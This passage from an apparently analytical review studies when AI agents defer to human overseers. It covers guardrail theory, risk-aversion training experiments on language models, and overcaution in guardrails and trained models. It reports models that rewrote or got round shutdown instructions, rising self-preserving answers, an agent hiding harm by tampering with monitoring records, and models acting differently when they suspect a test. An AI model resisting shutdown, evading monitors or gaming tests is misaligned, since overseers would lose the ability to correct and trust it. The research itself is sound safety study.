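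The results are much better if the mentor follows a policy simple enough for standard methods to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then act on what it has learned in familiar situations and ask the mentor when a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. Its rate of asking and its risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

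Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that must earn high reward as well as avoid disaster. Such an agent may become self-sufficient only slowly. If a situation has a single relevant feature, the bound on the number of questions grows as the three-quarters power of the number of steps, or about 32,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. With ten features the bound is more than 500,000, so an agent in a complicated world might need to ask about half the time.

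A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can only act or abstain, which resembles the choice between acting without asking and shutting down. Caution works if new situations resemble past ones closely enough for the agent to explore safely. If every situation is equally unfamiliar, the agent can't explore safely, so it can't learn when acting would be worthwhile.

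### Blocking what a plausible theory calls harmful

Worst-case reasoning can also go into a separate guardrail that blocks an agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to be willing to defer. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the right member sees. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it never underestimates the danger.

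To keep far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the guardrail admits a theory only if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the true theory stays in the set for ever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm estimate there is at least as high as the true risk. If the true theory starts at 0.001 and the designers want 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00001. The gap between β and 1 was the same size in Cohen and Hutter's case, because both proofs use the same limit on how much probability the true theory can lose.

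Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails in a simulation where an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and an unusually high reward set off an explosion. When α was very small, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. A guardrail with a proven safety guarantee can therefore prevent the agent from doing much useful work, and the researchers list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

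The guardrail may also help against an agent that hides the harm it does. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only what the monitoring system will record. The two fit the evidence equally well until the first error in the record, so the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

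In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the approach further by proposing to train a predictor only to explain a fixed body of data, so that its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail then uses the predictor's estimates of harm. Their safety guarantee is relative to the best predictions that the data and prior support, which can be wrong. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the theorem does not cover misspecification.

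The 2026 guardrail compares the predicted harm from an action with the predicted harm from abstaining, and blocks the action only if it is worse by more than a set margin. This makes sense when stopping is itself dangerous, but it would also let an agent take control if the predicted chance of disaster were 40 per cent with the agent in control and 50 per cent if the system abstained. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 10 per cent would block the agent, but would leave people facing the higher predicted risk.

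## What do experiments on current AI systems show?

None of the following experiments tests the full question. A full test would give a language model reason to doubt its own judgement, an overseer who can also be wrong, and a way to get past her. It could be quite short. Suppose the model faces the choice from the running example, with p at 0.9 and ε at 0.12, in three versions. In the first, it has no reason to doubt these figures. In the second, the action is certain to be good under one theory and a coin toss under another, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The third is like the first, but every gain and loss is ten times larger. The three decision rules then predict different patterns of choice:

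| Version | Averaging | Maxmin | Robust control (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted odds | Act | Act | Act |
| Two theories | Act | Defer | Act |
| Trusted odds, ten times the stakes | Act | Act | Defer |

The proposed test is new and assumes that the robust-control agent uses the weighted average of the theories as its reference model. An agent that trusted its odds but disliked risk could make the same choices, so the test couldn't distinguish fear of error from dislike of risk.

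### Training models to avoid gambles

Forethought's plan to pay cautious AI systems for their cooperation has led to the most developed experiments. Developers can't safely offer a system the chance to seize the world's resources during training, so they have to hope that caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical gambles for resources far beyond the size of the world economy. They counted choosing a likelier, smaller prize as "Cooperate" and choosing a less likely, much larger one as "Rebel".

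Before training, the model cooperated about 2 per cent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, raised this to about 70 per cent, as did tie training, which adds questions where two or more options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 52 per cent. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs, raised it to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that caution can carry over from small stakes to astronomical ones, but not yet consistently enough to rely on.

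*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* repeats three of these methods on newer models and adds a fourth. In character training, one copy of the model reads a description of a cautious agent, and a second copy learns to respond as the first does without seeing the description. These are the percentages of "Cooperate" choices at astronomical stakes:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimisation | Character training |
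|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 69 | 46 | 41 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4 | 63 | 58 | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 12 | 39 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 34 | 87 | 4 | 97 |

No method works best on every model. The comparison also favours character training, because its figures come from the best of twelve descriptions, while each of the other methods was run only once.

A high score may not mean that a model has learned the intended rule. In one medium-stakes question, an agent with $70,000 can choose between two gambles. The first has a 14 per cent chance of losing it all and an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22 per cent chance of losing it all and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. The target agent has a risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar, so it values both gains almost equally and only has to compare the chances of losing everything. A model could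 get this right by always choosing the option less likely to lead to a loss.

The researchers therefore also asked 64 questions in which the target agent should take the gamble. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B, which had scored 97 per cent at astronomical stakes, never took it. When it could split a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble. It behaved more like an agent that shuts itself down than one that defers. Both character-trained Qwen models took the favourable gamble nearly every time, so the method doesn't always produce this much caution.

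The same Gemma model also chose "steal" options more often, going from 18 to 38.5 per cent on questions designed to test for this. "Steal" is the researchers' label for options that appeal to an agent with far too much risk aversion. The increase gives some experimental support to Forethought's warning that extreme caution favours small, safe offences, although the questions do not involve actual theft.

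The effect of training also depended on what was at stake. The Gemma model's rate of cautious choices rose from 23 to 81 per cent for its own computing time, but only from 21 to 26 per cent for a user's money, and it stayed at 15 per cent for lives. The model had been told in the description to apply its caution to its own resources and to follow users' preferences about theirs. An assistant trained this way might become more careful with its own wages but not when booking Alice's hotel.

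Ordinary safety training may also make models somewhat more cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by between 2 and 8 per cent.

### When the odds are unknown

Most of these questions state the odds in numbers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* also includes questions that use words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and the best character-trained models made the cautious choice in at least 95 per cent of them. But these models were instructed in their descriptions to turn such words into numbers before choosing. Doing so replaces vague odds with a single set of odds, which removes the ambiguity that a model might otherwise dislike.

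An agent can be indifferent to risk and still avoid unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found this combination in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. With known odds, the model chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost exactly as an agent that maximises its average winnings would. But when offered a choice between a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mixture, it showed near-complete aversion to the unknown odds.

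An agent that averaged over the possible mixtures would be indifferent between the two bets if that average matched the known odds, while a maxmin agent would prefer the known odds. But the result doesn't establish that the model follows the maxmin rule. Tak and colleagues measured how often the model chose the known odds, and it would score just as high if it were indifferent and always broke ties that way, or if it believed the unknown mixture was unfavourable.

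Raising the prize on the unknown bet would help separate these explanations. Suppose the known bet pays $100. A model that was only breaking ties would switch as soon as the unknown bet paid slightly more. A maxmin model that allowed for a winning chance as low as 40 per cent would switch only when the unknown bet paid more than $125.

The model's attitudes also changed easily. When prompted to act frightened, it almost never gambled, whatever the expected payoff. When prompted to act sad, it became slightly more averse to unknown odds, but adding a signal for sadness to its internal activity made it less averse. If a few words can change a model's attitude this much, designers can't assume that an attitude measured in one setting will hold in another.

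Even a stable dislike of unknown odds doesn't necessarily lead a model to defer. If a model has a long record of its own successes but a new overseer, it has much more evidence about the odds of success when it acts than when it defers. Its dislike of unknown odds would then be a reason to act without asking.

Tests on earlier models give some evidence of how such attitudes change with size. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several models classic psychology questions, including Ellsberg's. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility, once. The newer Claude 3 Haiku gave it three times and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility moved its answers modestly towards expected utility maximisation.

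*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measures how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit expected utility as the randomness of their output changes. It uses 30 urn gambles with three levels of ambiguity. *From Insurance to Urns*, which explains the background to this work, warns that using Ellsberg-style gambles this way is not the same as testing for ambiguity aversion. A poor fit could reflect careless choices as well as a dislike of unknown odds.

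In practice, an agent may have to learn its overseer's error rate from her past decisions instead of reading it in a prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared how 20 models chose when they were told the odds and when they learned them from experience. Reasoning models chose in much the same way in both cases, but conversational models didn't. Tests that state an overseer's error rate may therefore poorly predict how a conversational model would treat an overseer whose error rate it had to learn.

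### Does a model hold back when it doubts itself?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success before making decisions about contracts. Their choices roughly maximized expected utility given the probabilities they reported, which looks more like averaging over possibilities than planning for the worst. But the researchers estimated each model's risk aversion from the same choices, so some of the apparent risk aversion could be fear that the reported probabilities are wrong.

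*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models that could answer or decline each question, with set scores for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Telling the models these scores improved their results when the penalty for a wrong answer was high, but not when it was low. In related tests, models answered too often when the risk was high and declined too often when it was low. Declining to answer is more like shutting down than deferring, because no human then makes a judgment that might be wrong.

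*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses a medical choice that is closer to the off-switch game. A model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The model is asked separately how likely the illness is, because the same choice can result from different beliefs combined with different views of how bad each outcome would be.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10 points for a wrong diagnosis and 1 point for deferring. A model that is 85 per cent sure should defer, because the expected penalty for answering is 1.5 points. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is only 4 points, a model that is 70 per cent sure should also defer, because the expected penalty is 1.2 points. With the 10-point penalty, a third model that is 95 per cent sure has an expected penalty of only 0.5 points, but it might still defer because it plans for a worst case in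 which its chance of being right is 85 per cent. Only the third model defers because it fears that its own estimate is wrong, and an observer who saw only the three deferrals couldn't tell which model that was.

### Getting round a shutdown

Experiments by Schlatter and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model accepts or bypasses human control. In Benavoli and colleagues' simplified description, a language model has three tasks and is warned during the first that starting the second will cause it to shut down. Some models allowed the shutdown. Others rewrote the shutdown instruction or found a way round it, then carried on with the tasks. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did this at least some of the time.

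Benavoli and colleagues explain this behaviour with the expected-utility argument behind Russell's remark about fetching the coffee. But an agent following either of the other two rules would make the same choice if it thought that resisting was better under every theory it took seriously. The experiment doesn't vary how much the model doubts its own judgement or how often the human makes mistakes, so it can't distinguish between the three rules.

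Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. None of the rules predicts this by itself, and one might expect the opposite, because developers normally use the system prompt for standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages. A model might infer something about the task from where the instruction appears. A simpler possibility is that training has taught models to respond differently to text in the two positions, without their having any stable view about human oversight.

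Training for caution might also affect a model's tendency to preserve itself. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found that cautious character training raised the rate of self-preserving answers in three of the four models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 48 per cent to an average of 64 per cent. But in all three models, a version trained to be indifferent to risk scored above the cautious average (69 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B), so caution is unlikely to be the main cause. The models' answers may also differ from what they do when a shutdown is coming.

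### An instruction to accept oversight

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and why, argues that Claude should accept human oversight because its training may have gone wrong. A model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, so people need to be able to find and correct them. The constitution allows Claude to disagree openly, but asks it not to undermine legitimate oversight.

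This resembles the argument that an agent should defer because it may be wrong, but under the constitution, Claude should give safety a strong priority whether or not it doubts its own judgement. The averaging agent in the running example acts without asking, but by the same standard it should still accept the overseer's decision.

Anthropic's reasoning for the hedge is evidence of what Anthropic fears, not of what decision rule Claude follows. A model that accepted a refusal might be weighing the chance of its own error, following an instruction or repeating a pattern from training. An experiment could help separate these explanations by keeping the instruction fixed while varying the evidence about how reliable the model and the overseer are.

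### Models that suspect a test

Recent models sometimes write that they may be taking a test, and such an experiment would also have to account for this.

This suspicion can change the agent's best choice even if its decision rule stays the same. In the running example, acting without asking is worth 0.2 more than deferring. Suppose that bypassing the overseer during a test brings a penalty of 1, perhaps because developers retrain the model. An averaging agent would then defer whenever it thought the chance of a test was above 20 per cent. It would still act without asking if it were confident that it was not being tested.

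Researchers could look for the difference in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always include everything that affects the model's choice. A model could therefore defer because it suspected a test, without mentioning the suspicion in its reasoning.
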